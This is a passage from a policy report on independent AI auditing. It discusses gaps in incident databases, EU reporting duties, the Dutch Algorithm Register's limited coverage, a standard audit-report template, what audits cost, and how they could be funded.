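Small differences at each step compound. If a dramatic accident has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six steps, it has a 53 percent chance of being listed (0.9⁶). A harm with a 50 percent chance at each step has a 1.6 percent chance of being listed. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

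Researchers who use these databases describe similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found no account in a child's own words and warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, notes that large English-speaking companies are overrepresented. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in the counts. An auditor who picked the company with the most entries could therefore punish it for being open about its failures.

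The number of users matters as well. A chatbot with 100 reports and 10 million users has 1 report per 100,000 users, while a welfare tool with 5 reports and 5,000 users has 1 per 1,000.

Laws are beginning to require companies to report incidents. The EU's AI Act gives them 2 to 15 days to report serious ones, whereas a public database can take months to add a case, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that the European Commission asks which product and software version failed, what went wrong and what probably caused it. The company can leave the definitive cause for a final report. An auditor who saw such a report would know which version to test.

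The weak point of incident records is verification. Public databases often rely on second-hand accounts, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, and may not establish causes. None of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry lists the tools the agent could use. Companies' reports to an authority may also reveal little unless an investigator follows them up.

Raji's 2021 proposal, which Stanford HAI describes, would have the United States set up a national incident reporting system and use it to decide which audits should come first. An oversight board would certify auditors, and a regulator would get them data from the companies they audit. For example, if 40 job applicants reported that interview software had garbled their speech, the system's staff could group the complaints and send an auditor to the vendor.

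Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission could run the system because it already had an incident database, a process for vetting outside auditors and enforcement powers. But the commission's main consumer-protection powers do not cover banks, so complaints about a bank's mortgage software would have to go to another regulator. The system would also need to audit some products at random to catch harms that nobody reports.

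### The Dutch Algorithm Register

A public register can reveal a system before anyone complains about it. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and researchers have since counted 34 registers in the EU, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The Dutch government launched a national register in 2022 (Digital Government, *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register*, 2025).

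A good entry gives an auditor a lot of useful information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a Dutch municipality's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who can receive welfare. The entry describes the data Avola uses, the laws it applies, the caseworkers' discretion, and how to complain or request documents. An outsider could use these details to write a precise freedom-of-information request.

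Other entries contain much less. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), a statement from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reported that only 5 percent of registered algorithms had an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. Entries can also be out of date, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check is.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Amsterdam had published 69, Maastricht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined. Nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch public bodies use, so the total gives little indication of what share the register covers.

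Two checks suggest that the Dutch register's coverage is poor. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which 5 percent, or about 22, were in the register. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the register's 1,507 entries with 168 Dutch entries in a separate European catalogue and found only nine matches. The comparison may have missed matches where the names differed, and many entries in the European catalogue are pilots, while the Dutch register mostly lists systems in use.

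Organisations also have some control over how their systems are classified. The court found that they had an incentive to classify them as low risk. In March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority said that organisations often mislabelled AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The authority wants the law to require public bodies to register their algorithms.

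The EU's database of high-risk AI will not fill all these gaps. It covers products that developers put on the market, so it leaves out simple decision rules that involve no AI but can still deprive someone of a benefit. It lists systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that the public cannot see.

Other countries' registers have different weaknesses. Das and Guha found that only the American inventory has a field for how people can appeal, and only the French and American ones have a field for outside evaluation. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics they looked for, but the average entry has only 55 percent of those fields filled in.

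### What a standard audit report should contain

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an audit, much as a model card accompanies a model. The summary covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each of these, the auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

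The researchers compared this template with 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators.

| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| The auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| The auditors' access, computing or time | 7 of 20 |
| How auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 of 20 |
| What would make the result out of date | 0 of 20 |

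Even the three reports that covered selection and contracts mostly described people hired for comparison tests, not the main audit team. Staufer and colleagues scored how much the reports disclosed, not how good the testing was. Some later reports, such as METR's on the Hugging Face breach, disclose far more.

A reader who wants to repeat an audit needs:

- the product's name, version and settings, and the dates of the tests
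- the exact inputs, or the rule for choosing them
- the raw outputs and the code that turned them into results
- the number of people or cases in each group, including those with missing data

A reader who wants to challenge it also needs:

- the reasons for choosing the measure and the pass mark, and whether the auditor set them before testing
- who selected and paid the auditor, and what the company could remove from the report
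- the company's reply, and a way to submit corrections
- the changes that would make the result out of date

Auditors may have to withhold some of this, such as personal records or a test they plan to use again. They could give it to a regulator or another auditor in confidence and say so in the report. A dishonest auditor could still put false information under every heading. Staufer and colleagues also warn that the paperwork could burden small groups.

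### What an outside audit costs

Few independent auditors publish their budgets, but several projects have reported enough to allow a rough estimate.

| Project | Staff | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell search for New York's hiring audits | Up to 195 hours of student searches, plus checks | 391 public websites | Almost none |
| Instacart price test | Staff who guided volunteers, mostly by video call | 437 volunteers, for 193 usable submissions | Almost none |
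| Facchini's test of venture-capital decisions | One author | Invented pitches and founders | 248,400 requests |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Three researchers for six days on site, plus other work | About 1,300 records from OpenAI | About $400,000 of free model use |

If a researcher costs $600 a day, the Cornell searches would have cost up to about $15,000 had the students been paid. A three-month audit by one person, or about 60 working days, would cost $36,000. At 1,000 tokens per request and $2 per million tokens, computing for the 248,400 requests in a test like Facchini's would cost only about $500.

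In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, computing cost more than labor. The 18 researcher-days on site would cost $10,800 at the same rate, and even ten times as much work would cost only about a quarter as much as the computing.

These estimates don't include legal work. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the amount needed to launch a single data-collection tool was "insane".

### Who could pay

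When grants fund an audit, donors or taxpayers pay for it and the auditor needs nothing from the company. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, supported a project led by Raji on open-source audit tools. But grants end, and someone still has to repair tools such as scrapers afterwards. Funders also influence which subjects get attention.

A levy would put the cost on developers, who might pass some of it on to customers. A charge of 0.1 percent on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough to pay for the computing in 25 inquiries like the one at OpenAI. The money would have to go into a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency, cites a call for "alternate funding for assurance work" to reduce conflicts of interest, but does not propose a levy.

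If the government provided computing for audits, taxpayers would bear the cost. The United States has launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which its planners wanted to offer researchers computing, datasets and testing tools. Auditors could use such a service to run models whose weights are public. For a closed model, they would still need an account with the developer, and they would need other funding for salaries. NTIA also reports a shortage of qualified evaluators, and one AI company told the agency that talent is concentrated in private laboratories.

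A levy makes most sense for audits that the law requires, because the companies that create the need for them would pay. Grants are better suited to work that no official has asked for, such as Gender Shades.

### Which resources would help most

Any ranking is a judgement, because the evidence comes from interviews and a few projects. This one puts first the obstacles that stop the most audits:

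1. Steady pay for staff would address the shortage of people, which affects every audit.
2. Registers backed by a legal duty would reveal systems that outsiders do not know about, especially in government.
3. Incident reports would help auditors decide which known systems to examine first.
4. Tools for collecting and cleaning data would reduce the most tedious part of the work.
5. Standard reports would let other people check and reuse the findings. They come fifth only because they depend on someone doing the audit, and they are cheap enough to adopt now.
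6. Computing would help with large investigations but matters little for most paired tests. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test, making the auditor's model 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.
7. More software for measuring performance would help least, because auditors already have plenty.

Computing power and measurement software are no use to an auditor who cannot legally obtain the model, its outputs or the records. The $400,000 of computing in the Hugging Face inquiry was useful only because OpenAI had handed over its files. Better scrapers would not help much if a company can sue the people who use them. Money can pay for a legal defence, but a safe harbour would protect more auditors at a lower cost. Registers and incident reports are useful even without access to the system, because outsiders can use them to work out whom to question and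 which documents to request.
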